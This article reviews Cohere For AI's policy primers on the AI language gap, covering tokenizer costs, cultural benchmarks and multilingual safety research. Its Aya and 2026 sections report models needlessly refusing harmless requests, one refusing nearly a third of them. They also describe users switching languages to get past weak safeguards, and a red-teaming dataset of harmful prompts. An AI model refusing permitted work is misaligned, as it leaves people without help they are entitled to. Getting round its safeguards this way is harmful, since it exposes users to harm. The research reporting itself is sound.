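# Cohere For AI's policy primers and "The AI Language Gap"

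## The primers, their readers, and the argument of "The AI Language Gap"

Cohere Labs is the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) to businesses and public bodies. The lab was called Cohere For AI until early 2025. In 2024 it began publishing policy primers, short papers that summarise research for people who work in policy and governance. The best known of them, *The AI Language Gap* (2024), argues that language models serve only a small part of the world's more than 7,000 languages, that this does harm, and that governments can help change it.

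### The lab and its documents

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, led the lab while it wrote the primers. Marzieh Fadaee, who co-wrote one of them, took over in September 2025. Her research is about giving language models "a genuine sense of place", according to World Summit AI's *Multilingual AI's Longitude Problem* (2026). Aidan Peppin, who leads the lab's policy work, is first author of the two later papers on language.

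The documents came out over about a year:

- 27 June 2024: *The AI Language Gap*, for people in policy and governance around the world.
- July 2024: *The Limits of Thresholds*, on rules that give a model extra scrutiny once its training has used more than a set amount of computation.
- December 2024: *Translating Safety*, by Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024), for researchers and policymakers.
- Early 2025: *Efficient AI*, on the energy that AI uses.
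- May 2025: *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), a longer paper by Peppin and colleagues for researchers, policymakers and governance experts. It carries the lab's new name.

Cohere also cited the primers on thresholds and energy when it warned against overregulation in its submission to the US government on the White House's AI Action Plan.

Axios's *AI's language gap* (2023) described the lab as a nonprofit, as did *Addressing the AI Language Gap*, a summary of the first primer by Radical Ventures, one of Cohere's investors. The company's website now calls it Cohere's machine-learning research lab, and Cohere Labs' *Research Papers* page lists work by the company's technical staff alongside the lab's. Cohere sells multilingual models, including one for translation, so its lab has a commercial reason to want public money for multilingual research. This doesn't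 make the argument wrong, but it makes outside measurements worth having, and there are plenty of them as of late 2026.

### Why models serve so few languages

Language models learn from text, and the amount of text in each language is badly out of proportion to its number of speakers. According to Radical Ventures' summary, about 16% of people speak English, but it accounts for about 63% of website content. The primer calls languages "low-resource" when computer scientists have studied them less and they lack the high-quality datasets that training requires. The term has little to do with how many people speak a language. Stanford University (2025), in an interview on the same problem, gave the example of Swahili, which has far more speakers than Welsh but less digitised text. In August 2026, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* still found the languages of low- and middle-income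 countries underrepresented online.

Developers often use machine translation to fill the gap, but the same shortage limits it. Translation systems learn from parallel text, which is the same passage in two languages, and good parallel text is hard to find for the languages that most need it. Peppin and colleagues add in *Translating Safety* that translation introduces its own errors and can lose nuance. A harmful request translated to test a model's safety may come out harmless or meaningless.

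*The Multilingual Divide* names two more causes. Access to computing power is unequal, which limits who can train a model or run large tests on one, and few AI researchers come from the communities concerned. These causes add to the data problem, because it takes a fluent speaker to notice that half of a dataset labelled as one language is in another, or that a question is phrased in a way no one would use.

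The 2025 paper also describes a cycle that could keep the gap open by itself. Developers now train new models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by existing models, and use existing models as judges to score new models' answers. Both methods work best in languages that the existing models already handle well. A model with good English can produce useful training text that improves the next model's English, but the same model's Yoruba may be too poor to train on. If a developer trains on it anyway, an AI judge with weak Yoruba may not detect the damage. Hooker made a similar point to Axios in 2023, predicting that the languages models already serve would be "defaulted to as the easiest way to generate new information".

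The lab argues that the language gap has three consequences. Speakers of languages that the models don't cover may fall behind as economies come to depend on AI. Models reflect Anglo-centric and North American views and marginalize other cultural perspectives. Every model also becomes less safe, because malicious users can switch to a language in which its safeguards are weak, and ordinary users of that language are less protected from harm. The evidence for the safety claim comes largely from Aya, the lab's open multilingual research project. The primer closes with four considerations for governments, on research funding, datasets, safety and knowledge sharing.

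Exclusion requires more assumptions than the other two consequences. It depends on a forecast of how central AI will become and on how well models work in the languages in question, which changes with every release. The other two would matter even to people who use AI only occasionally.

### What a token costs

Price can also exclude speakers of some languages. Models read and write text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers charge by the token. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep a common English word whole but break an Amharic word into many pieces. When it does, the Amharic speaker pays more to say the same thing.

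*The African Language Tax* (2026) measures this for 20 African languages. It ran the same sentences in each language through 11 tokenizers, so that only the language differed. With OpenAI's GPT-5 tokenizer, Amharic needed 7.4 times as many tokens as English.

Suppose a report takes 10,000 tokens in English and a provider charges $10 per million tokens. The English version costs 10 cents to process. The Amharic version takes 74,000 tokens and costs 74 cents. The model would also take about 7.4 times as long to write the report in Amharic. The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, holds less Amharic too. A window of 128,000 tokens fits only as much Amharic text as would take about 17,300 tokens in English (128,000 ÷ 7.4), so an Amharic user has to split some documents that an English user can submit whole.

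Amharic is one of the worst-affected languages. The median African language in the study needed 1.88 times as many tokens as English, so its users pay 88% more for the same text and can fit about 53% as much in the context window. The worst case was N'Ko, a West African script, which needed 8.92 times as many tokens as English and could fit only 11% as much text.

Tokenizers are getting better. An older one from OpenAI averaged 3.31 times the English token count across these languages, and the best now available, in Google's Gemma 4, averages 2.38. More training text in the neglected languages probably won't close the remaining gap. For *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, researchers trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. Large differences between languages remained even though they held the amount of data, its content and the vocabulary size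 equal, so the dominance of English in training data is only part of the cause. Falling prices help everyone but don't change the ratio between languages.

### Testing for culture as well as language

Developers can check fairly easily whether a model can read Swahili, but it is harder to test whether the model has a North American outlook, partly because the usual tests reflect that outlook too. The standard example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US history and US law. Developers often just translate MMLU to test a model in other languages.

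*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined what such a test rewards. The lab led the project, with partners at universities and companies. The researchers drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had 200 annotators mark whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region or a dialect of English. At least three annotators reviewed each question, and the majority view determined its label. The researchers also produced the full test in 42 languages. Professionals corrected the translations for 14 of these, volunteers worked on 11, and 16 remained machine translations.

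By this count, 28% of the questions need cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. The share is 68% in the humanities and a few percent in science and engineering. Of the questions that need geographic knowledge, 84.9% are about North America or Europe.

*Translating Safety* gives the 28% figure as the share of MMLU questions that require knowledge of Western culture, while *The Multilingual Divide* refers to culture-specific knowledge. The confusion goes back to the original paper, which uses the "Western" wording in its introduction but defines the 28% in its analysis as questions that require knowledge of any culture, region or dialect. The second definition is correct because it matches what the annotators did. About 45% of the questions in that 28% involve cultural knowledge, and 86.5% of the culture labels are Western, so about 11% of MMLU requires Western cultural knowledge in the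 strict sense. Including Western geography raises the share to roughly 24%. MMLU does lean heavily towards the West, but policymakers who quote the 28% from *Translating Safety* are overstating what the annotators found.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models separately on the flagged and unflagged questions, and compared both rankings with the one for the whole sample. The ranking on the flagged questions differed from the overall one by an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, against 3.4 for the unflagged questions. Some of that difference arises because the unflagged questions make up 72% of the sample, which makes their ranking more like the overall one. The advice to report the two groups separately doesn't depend on this difference.

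Relabelling MMLU can show its bias but can't supply questions about Peru or Nepal, so the lab worked with the Swiss university EPFL and others on a second test, *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024). It gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from real school and university tests, professional certificates and other local exams, rather than using translations. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better on world history than on regional history, which *Translating Safety* presents as a sign of missing local knowledge.

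Developers have taken up at least some of this. In early 2026, Anthropic included Global-MMLU results in a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model). In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same period, Anthropic measured the accuracy gap between English and several low-resource languages.

### How much of the gap remains in 2026

The primer's account of weak performance outside a few big languages is now out of date in some respects. For the best commercial models, the gap is now modest in the languages that people test. On the reading-comprehension questions in *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in the region's low-resource languages. On the medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), commercial models averaged between 79% and 84% across Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

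Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worse. None of the open or specialised medical models in *HealMed* scored above 60% in those three languages. Translation shows a similar split. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has models translate a text through a series of languages and back into the original one. This gets around the problem of weak AI judges, because a judge can compare the final text directly with the original in the same language. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 through high-resource languages and 79.4 through low-resource ones. The next-best model, the open-weight Qwen3.5, fell to 64.4 through low-resource languages.

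This matters for the exclusion argument. A local company or health ministry that wants to adapt a model, or keep its data in the country, will usually need an open one. If it buys access to a commercial model for its better quality, it pays the token penalty.

The gap is also closing, at least in translation. In *M-GATE* (2026), the models' average score in low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive releases, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. Scores in high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. They had little room to rise, which exaggerates the contrast, but a gain from 0.33 to 0.74 is still large. In *The Token Tax* (2025), models that reason at length before they answer also cut the gap between English and African languages on the hardest subject from 25 points to between 12 and 14.

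These trends do not fit well with the cycle that Peppin and colleagues described. If synthetic data and AI judges mainly reinforced the leading languages, the others should be falling further behind, but in these tests they are catching up. The cycle could still be real but weaker than whatever is helping the other languages catch up. It could even reverse, because once a model writes decent Swahili, its output becomes usable training data. The cycle remains plausible for languages that no model handles well yet.

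Language seems to matter very little when a model is given the relevant text. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on about 23,000 questions about articles in 18 languages. Their scores averaged 0.016 lower in the lower-resource languages than in Portuguese, or under two points on a scale of 100.

The 2024 diagnosis holds up best when models are tested on facts about particular places. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) extended the exam collection to 91 languages and 86 countries, with more than 220,000 questions. It separated regional facts that are well documented worldwide, such as major historical events, from those found mostly in local sources, such as folk practices, regional cooking and minor historical figures. Every model did worse on the local kind, with an average drop of 14.5 points for the four commercial models.

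| Model | Well-documented regional facts | Facts from local sources | All questions, original language | All questions, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 64.7 |
| Aya Expanse 32B (open) | 57.2 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 55.1 |
| Tiny Aya Global (open) | 35.9 | 30.1 | 34.9 | 40.8 |

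The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 25%. Stronger commercial models have come out since, so the top rows probably understate the current best. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions imperfectly, and human checkers agreed with 76% of its labels.

Surprisingly, the last two columns show that the three large commercial models do better when a question is in its original language than in English translation, while most of the open models do worse. For the leading systems, the local language is therefore no longer the main obstacle. They may recall local facts more easily in the language they learned them in, although a translation that loses detail would produce the same pattern. Anthropic tells customers in *Multilingual support* that Claude performs consistently across widely spoken and lower-resource languages. Even if that is true of reading and reasoning, a user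 in Paraguay may still get worse answers about Paraguay.

A shared language doesn't guarantee shared rules either, since speed limits and voting ages vary among Spanish-speaking countries. Cohere took up this line of work in Canada in May 2026, when it announced a research collaboration on multilingual and multicultural testing with Mila (2026), the Montreal AI institute, beginning with Quebec French.

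The lab's own models are in the bottom rows of the table. It built Aya Expanse in 2024 for 23 languages, so the model was not designed for most of the 91, and Tiny Aya is very small. But Tiny Aya was promoted as supporting languages more equally, and *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that it is still heavily skewed towards high-resource ones. In that study, all six families of open models scored between 60% and 69% in the languages with the least data, on a test where guessing gives 50%. The best family scored nearly 99% in the languages with the most data.

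The primer's opening claim, that models cover only a small percentage of the world's languages, is the hardest to check. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* repeated it in nearly the same terms in 2026. Developers sometimes claim far wider coverage, as Meta does in giving 1,600 languages for its speech recognition. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* objects that such numbers have not led to reliable tools in practice, and it counts 4 billion people whose languages and local conditions AI represents poorly. Even the 91 languages of INCLUDE-2.0 are little more than 1% of those spoken today. The encouraging 2026 test results come from languages with enough written exams, translators and paid annotators to build a test, and the thousands of others are probably worse off.

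## How the Aya research supports the claim about safety

The lab's most distinctive claim is that working in more languages makes AI safer for everyone. In *Translating Safety*, Peppin and colleagues write that even a little extra multilingual data "can raise robustness and safety for all users".

The claim about safety could be true in two ways. The lab argues that weaker safeguards outside English put all users at risk, so strengthening them protects English speakers too. This argument only requires that the gap in safeguards exists and that training can narrow it. Safety training might also transfer between languages, so that a model trained to behave well in Hindi also behaves better in English. Showing this requires comparing models that had safety training in fewer and in more languages. Aya offers a good deal of evidence for the lab's argument and much less for transfer.

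### The volunteers and their data

Aya began as an attempt to collect data for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions using example requests and answers. Almost all such data was in English. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how 2,997 people in 119 countries registered on a website where they could write a request and its answer in their own language, correct an existing example, or rate someone else's. Over eight months they produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages.

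The researchers then added far more material that took less work to produce. Fluent speakers wrote templates that turned 44 existing datasets into requests and answers, and a translation program translated 19 datasets into 101 languages. The full collection has 513 million pairs in 114 languages, so the volunteers' examples make up about 0.04% of it.

The volunteers often worked in difficult conditions. At first, the website required an account with the chat service Discord, which people in some countries couldn't use, so the organisers also allowed Google accounts. Power cuts ended video calls early. A group of 35 Burmese speakers started strongly but withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar, and the Armenian coordinator left because of the conflict in Armenia. The organisers wanted to send T-shirts as thanks, but shipping one to Palestine would have cost $294, and no carrier they tried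 could deliver to Somalia or Yemen.

Participation was also very uneven. A small number of people wrote most of the examples, and some languages depend largely on one or two contributors. As Singh and colleagues point out, the French examples might cover the history and food of France in detail but include little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

### Fewer languages, better models

The first model, Aya 101, came out in February 2024. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers built it by instruction-tuning mT5 in 101 languages, 51 of which they classed as low-resource. mT5 is an existing multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In human comparisons across seven languages, Aya 101 won 75% of the time against mT0x, an earlier type of model they had retrained on the same 101 languages.

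Covering so many languages can hurt a model's performance, because a model of a given size has limited capacity and each added language takes up some of it. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality". A larger model eases the problem. When Üstün and colleagues trained versions with 1.2 billion and 13 billion parameters, average accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose from 45.9% to 73.9%. They suspected that even the larger model was too small for 101 languages.

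The lab's next model, Aya 23, covered only 23 languages. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), the team cut the number because adding languages in bulk was hurting performance. *ChiKhaPo* (2025) notes that the 8-billion-parameter version outperforms the larger Aya 101 in the languages it covers. It also has a different architecture, so covering fewer languages may not fully explain the improvement. Aya Expanse and Aya Vision, which also handles images, kept to 23 languages. According to *The Multilingual Divide*, over half the world's population speaks at least one of these languages.

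Tiny Aya, from 2026, returned to broader language coverage. It supports more than 70 languages with only 3.35 billion parameters, according to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026). Cohere also released regional versions, which BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu* lists as Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. These are another way around the capacity problem because each version can focus on fewer languages. A later reasoning model covers 44 languages plus English but reasons in English, according to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*.

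Cutting coverage to 23 languages also narrowed the lab's safety research. After Aya 101, the lab ran its main safety experiments on the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 in six languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Üstün and colleagues classify all six as higher-resourced. Most of the evidence therefore does not directly cover the languages the lab is most worried about.

### Teaching a model to refuse

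The exception is the safety work on Aya 101 itself, which included tests in eleven languages, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. Üstün and colleagues first tried the easiest method, a preamble. This standing instruction comes before each request and tells the model to check for harmful content and decline if it finds any. With the preamble in the user's own language, Aya refused 88% of harmful requests on average, with a low of 72% in Scottish Gaelic. But preambles are known to make models refuse harmless requests too. In early experiments, this one also made the model about 19% more likely to produce toxic text about racial and gender groups when completing open-ended sentences.

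Safety context distillation is a way to keep the refusals and drop the preamble. It has three steps:

1. A "teacher" model, here an early version of Aya, receives harmful requests with the preamble and writes refusals.
2. The researchers remove the preamble and pair each refusal with the bare request.
3. A "student" model trains on these pairs, mixed in with its ordinary instruction data, and learns to refuse without the preamble.

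Machine translation extended the training requests to all 101 languages, with 1,360 requests per language, and the refusals made up 3% of the training mixture. On average, the student gave harmful answers to 5% of test requests, compared with 12% for its teacher even with the preamble.

*Aya Model* reports an overall 78–89% reduction in harmful answers, as judged by human experts, and both of the lab's later papers on language repeat the figure. That figure doesn't quite match the detailed results. Human annotators rated 89–90% of the original model's answers harmful, against 4–11% after distillation, a fall of 78 to 86 percentage points, or about 88% to 96% in relative terms. The reported figure therefore probably understates the method's effect.

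The human ratings covered only English, Arabic and Hindi, though. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged all eleven test languages, and it was somewhat more lenient than the humans on the answers both rated. The test requests also came from one of the two collections that supplied the training requests, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

Quality fell slightly, with scores on general benchmarks dropping by 0.2 to 3.2 points. When people compared answers to ordinary requests, they preferred the original model 36% of the time and the safer one 28%, and the rest were ties. Üstün and colleagues suspect that the refusals were too repetitive to make good training data. *Translating Safety* mentions the drop in quality, but *The Multilingual Divide* omits it and calls distillation a simple protocol with "large immediate benefits".

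The results for the original model may matter more for the lab's argument. Before any safety training, Aya 101 was about equally harmful in English, Arabic and Hindi. This suggests that the gap in other models comes from safety training that concentrates on English, not from the languages themselves. GPT-4 counted fewer harmful responses from the original model in Zulu (65%) and Scottish Gaelic (71%), because the model wrote these languages too badly to be much use to someone with bad intentions. That protection disappears as models improve, so a model that learned to write better Zulu without safety training in Zulu would become more dangerous.

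### Global and local harm

Translated requests can't test for harms that an English speaker would not think of. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino wrote 7,419 harmful prompts, known as the Aya Red-teaming dataset. They labelled each harm as global if people worldwide would recognise it, or local if understanding it takes knowledge of a particular culture or history. One Filipino prompt, on why the Badjao shouldn't receive an education, is local because a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out. About a third of the prompts are local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

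The researchers used some of these prompts to compare two kinds of training on the six languages that Aya 23 covers. They used a model to generate more prompts by rephrasing them, collected two answers to each from different models, and used GPT-4 to choose the better one. Supervised training uses only the better answer. Preference training uses both, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the main experiment, safety examples made up 15% of the data and general requests made up the rest.

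Supervised training cut harmful answers by 56.6% compared with the starting model. Adding preference training afterwards gave a similar cut of 54.7% but improved general answers. GPT-4 preferred these to the starting model's answers 71% of the time, compared with 67.4% after supervised training alone. Preference training without the supervised step did worse on both measures. On the native speakers' own prompts, the combined method reduced harm in every language, by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but only 32.1% in French, where local harm increased for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

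The researchers also trained models on only one kind of harm. With preference training, examples of local harm alone cut global harm by 77.8%, compared with 66.2% for examples of global harm and 64.3% for both kinds together. Local examples also cut local harm the most, by 71.1%, compared with 59.3% for global examples and 59.7% for both. This is encouraging for anyone who collects culture-specific data, but it is odd that adding global examples to the local ones made the model worse at avoiding global harm. With supervised training alone, local examples had a much smaller advantage over global ones. Results from a single small model can't settle whether local examples are better training data.

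In *Translating Safety*, Peppin and colleagues reasonably take the result as a sign of shared learning between the two kinds of harm. The result doesn't show that one language helps another, because all these models were trained on all six languages.

The choice of judge is a bigger problem here than for Aya 101, because GPT-4 both picked the answers the models learned from and graded the models. The models were in effect trained to match their grader's preferences. Native speakers who rated a sample of the answers to harmful prompts found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did. They judged 56.7% of the starting model's answers harmful, compared with GPT-4's 30.8%. After preference training, they still judged 30.5% harmful, compared with GPT-4's 14.4%. Aakanksha and colleagues call this a high level of agreement. Harm fell by both measures, by 46% on the human ratings and 53% on GPT-4's.

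### Merging models instead of mixing data

Developers usually make a model both safe and useful by mixing safety examples with general ones. Model merging is an alternative in which they train separate models and combine the weights. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, merged a model trained only on safety data with one trained only on general data, and compared the result with the 15% mix. They tried four methods:

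- Linear merging takes a weighted average, so a weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 if both count equally.
- SLERP moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.
- TIES discards small changes from training and, where the models changed a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes that agree with the dominant direction.
- DARE-TIES randomly drops some of the changes before it applies TIES.

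| Model | Harm cut, supervised | General wins, supervised | Harm cut, preference | General wins, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix with 15% safety data | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

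All figures are percentages relative to the starting model, with GPT-4 as judge. The gains over mixing cited in the paper's abstract, up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety, come from different models. The linear merge that gained 8.6 points in general performance was 7.5 points worse on safety, and the TIES merge that gained 10.4 points on safety lost 7.4 in general performance. Four of the eight merges were less safe than the mix. SLERP with preference-trained models was the best compromise, gaining 3.1 points in general performance and 7.0 in safety.

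The second row of the table weakens the case for merging. The model preference-trained only on safety data was safer than every merge, and it also beat the mix on general requests. The researchers had included it as an upper limit on safety and expected its general performance to suffer. *The Multilingual Divide* tells policymakers that merging shows models can be made safer without performing worse in general. That is true of SLERP, but it is also true of this much simpler approach, at least on a test of 200 general requests per language.

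Merging models by language is more direct evidence of whether languages help each other. Aakanksha and colleagues trained one model per language, each on safety and general data, and merged them with TIES. Merging all six reduced harm by up to 6.6% more than training one model on all six languages, and improved general performance by 3.8%. But merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better, by about 2% on safety and 6% on general performance. The researchers see this as some evidence that languages interfere with one another, the opposite of what the primers suggest. These three languages are also closely related, so the comparison can't separate the effect of merging fewer languages from the effect of their similarity.

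English did not clearly benefit either. It gained the least of the six languages from merging preference-trained models. With supervised models, SLERP was safer than the mix in Hindi and French but less safe in the other four languages, which the averages don't show. In English, the harm reduction fell from 69.1% to 64.4%.

The most direct test of transfer would compare a model with safety training in English alone against one with the same training in several languages, and measure the safety of both in English. None of these three papers reports that experiment. Peppin and colleagues cite other work from the lab in which preference training in more languages improved overall performance, which isn't a measure of safety.

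### Independent evidence from 2026

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), from ETH Zurich, is the best outside check. It turned 200 harmful English requests into more than 200,000 prompts in 60 languages, some of them harmless lookalikes, and measured how often open models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. An AI system graded the answers.

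| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

The figures are percentages. Olmo fits the lab's account: it looks flawless in English but fails about one time in seven in other languages. Llama, however, is less safe in English than in other languages, and Qwen is almost perfectly safe in all of them while refusing few harmless requests. GPT-OSS is just as safe as Qwen but refuses nearly a third of the harmless requests. The true rate of needless refusal is probably lower for every model, because human reviewers agreed that only 65% of the supposedly harmless prompts were harmless. On a second set of requests,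 Gemma's result reversed, and it did worse in translation. The translated prompts also differ from the originals in wording, so language may not explain the whole difference.

So it is no longer accurate to say that models in general are less safe outside English. Some are, sometimes by a lot, and English tests don't reveal which. Model size may partly explain this. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to children, the safety score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 3.65 in English to 2.93 in Mandarin, while a 70-billion-parameter one scored 3.92 in English and 3.99 in Mandarin. If larger models in general carry their safety training across languages better, the Aya experiments on small models overstate the problem for the leading systems. But size is not enough by itself, since the largest Apertus model still does worse in translation.

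Neuwinger and colleagues also support the distinction between global and local harm. They rewrote some prompts around local groups, institutions and events. Most models gave fewer harmful answers to these than to plain translations, but some of the requests they failed on were different, so testing only the translations would have missed some failures.

Their training results are better evidence for transfer than anything in the three Aya papers. They gave several small models supervised training and then preference training on safety data in up to 44 languages. The share of harmful answers across the 60 test languages fell from 21.5% to 2.9% for one Olmo model and from 15.9% to 2.0% for a Llama model. Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included, so a community without safety data in its own language can benefit from data in other languages.

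Strong transfer between languages supports the idea that multilingual safety work helps people beyond the languages it covers, but it also weakens the case for collecting safety data in every language. Aakanksha and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which preference training in English alone reduced toxic output in other languages. Data from particular places would still matter for local harm, which depends on facts that a model can't learn from examples in another language.

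The gains in the Zurich experiments also came with larger drawbacks than the lab found with Aya 101. The Llama model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 84.0 to 68.5, and the share of harmless requests that the Olmo model refused rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.

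## What governments are asked to do about language, and what has followed

The lab's advice to governments became more concrete between June 2024 and May 2025. The four considerations in the first primer are so brief and general that a government could agree with all of them and change nothing. Cohere Labs asks policymakers to fund multilingual research, support the creation of datasets, recognise that multilingual work makes every model safer, and encourage researchers, developers and communities to share what they know.

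The recommendations in *The Multilingual Divide* are closer to something an official could put in a budget or a letter to a developer.

| Subject | June 2024 | December 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Support their creation | Use annotators who know different languages and cultures | Open test sets, both translated and local; long-term annotation in endangered languages (opening box only) |
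| Safety | Recognise that multilingual work makes all models safer | Cover many languages and cultures, at every stage of training | Check which languages published safety work covers |
| Transparency | Encourage openness and knowledge-sharing | Report which languages a model covers | Report the languages supported, and performance in each (opening box only) |
| Research | Direct resources to it | No separate request | Funding and computing power; training programmes (conclusion only) |

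The December list is aimed mostly at developers. Peppin and colleagues want them to deal with other languages throughout training, not just at the end. The 2025 list omits that request and the claim that extra languages make all users safer, though the 2025 paper still argues that weak multilingual safeguards put everyone at risk. The main addition is a request for computing power for multilingual safety research, especially in regions that have little of it.

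The 2025 paper gives two differing versions of its recommendations. In the opening box, it asks governments to fund long-term annotation in endangered languages, but in the conclusion it asks them only to "enable" annotators from diverse backgrounds. The box also suggests that developers report a model's performance in each language, while the conclusion mentions only which languages the model covers. This looks like an editing slip, but it matters to anyone who reads only one version. A developer can list supported languages with almost no effort, whereas reporting results for each language takes work and can be embarrassing.

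### Who would do what

Research funders and culture or education ministries are the obvious bodies to act on datasets, and could pay universities and language institutes to build tests. Translated tests allow comparison between languages. Tests written locally catch what translation misses, but their scores aren't comparable because the questions differ. Success would be better measured by whether fluent speakers outside the project accept a sample of the questions, and whether developers then publish results on the tests, than by the number of datasets produced.

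The lab's own experience complicates its advice about human annotators. In the Aya project, combining human-written examples with translated and template-based ones worked better than using the human-written ones alone, because the extra data in rare languages outweighed the awkward phrasing. Okolo and Tano (2024), in *Closing the gap*, warn that machine translation can widen the divide between languages as well as narrow it. A funder with little money should probably save its fluent speakers for writing and correcting tests, where an error misleads everyone who uses the results. It should also let people contribute by phone, since 46% of users of Aya's data-collection site were on mobile browsers.

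Transparency could be checked only if developers published the information, which governments could ask for when they buy or test AI systems. The coverage of safety research is easier to check, because a university could count how many of a year's published safety reports include results in languages other than English. Peppin and colleagues note that language was not prominent in either the safety commitments that 16 companies signed in Seoul in 2024 or the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes.

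Public computing centres could reserve time for multilingual research, since even testing an existing model strains a research group's resources in parts of Africa and Southeast Asia. The effect of this support would be hard to measure, because scores in low-resource languages have been rising with each new generation of models anyway. A funder would have to compare the languages it supported with similar ones it didn't.

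### A coverage report for one model

Developers don't routinely list the languages their models support, and it isn't obvious what counts as support. Web text labelled as one language often contains others, so most models have been trained on many languages by accident. The 2025 paper argues that it is more useful to know how much deliberate work a developer put into each language and what the developer found in testing.

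A coverage report for Aya Expanse, for example, would list its 23 languages and give results for general quality and safety in each. The lab's public test sets could supply some of these results. Its Aya Evaluation Suite has 250 human-written prompts in each of seven languages, for testing longer, open-ended answers. Its red-teaming set has harmful prompts written by native speakers of eight languages.

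| Language | Supported by Aya Expanse | Human-written general prompts | Native speakers' harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hindi | Yes | No | Yes |
| Turkish | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vietnamese | Yes | No | No |
| Filipino | No | No | Yes |
| Yoruba | No | Yes | No |

English and Arabic are the only languages with a "yes" in every column. The red-teaming set covers only six of the 23 languages the model supports. It also includes Serbian and Filipino, which the model doesn't support. For the other 17 supported languages, an honest report would have to state whether the developer used translated prompts, used another test, or did no safety testing.

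The report would also need to state the number of prompts. If a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, a test with 200 prompts will usually produce a figure between 6% and 14%, so a small difference between two languages on a test that short is weak evidence of a real one. With 900 prompts, roughly the average per language in the red-teaming set, the range narrows to between 8% and 12%.

Suppose the health ministry of the Philippines wants to use the model to answer patients' questions in English and Filipino. The report would show that the developer doesn't claim to support Filipino. The ministry could run the existing Filipino prompts and add some about local medicine. If the results were bad, it could restrict the system to English or have a nurse check the Filipino answers. A Turkish ministry would find its language on the supported list but would have to commission its own harmful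 prompts to test the model.

If regulators test only the languages that a developer claims to support, the easiest way to comply is to claim fewer. The French developer Mistral claimed only a handful, according to the lab's 2025 paper, yet people relied on its models heavily in others. The primers don't suggest it, but to close this loophole regulators would need results for the languages that people in their country use, whether or not the developer advertises them.

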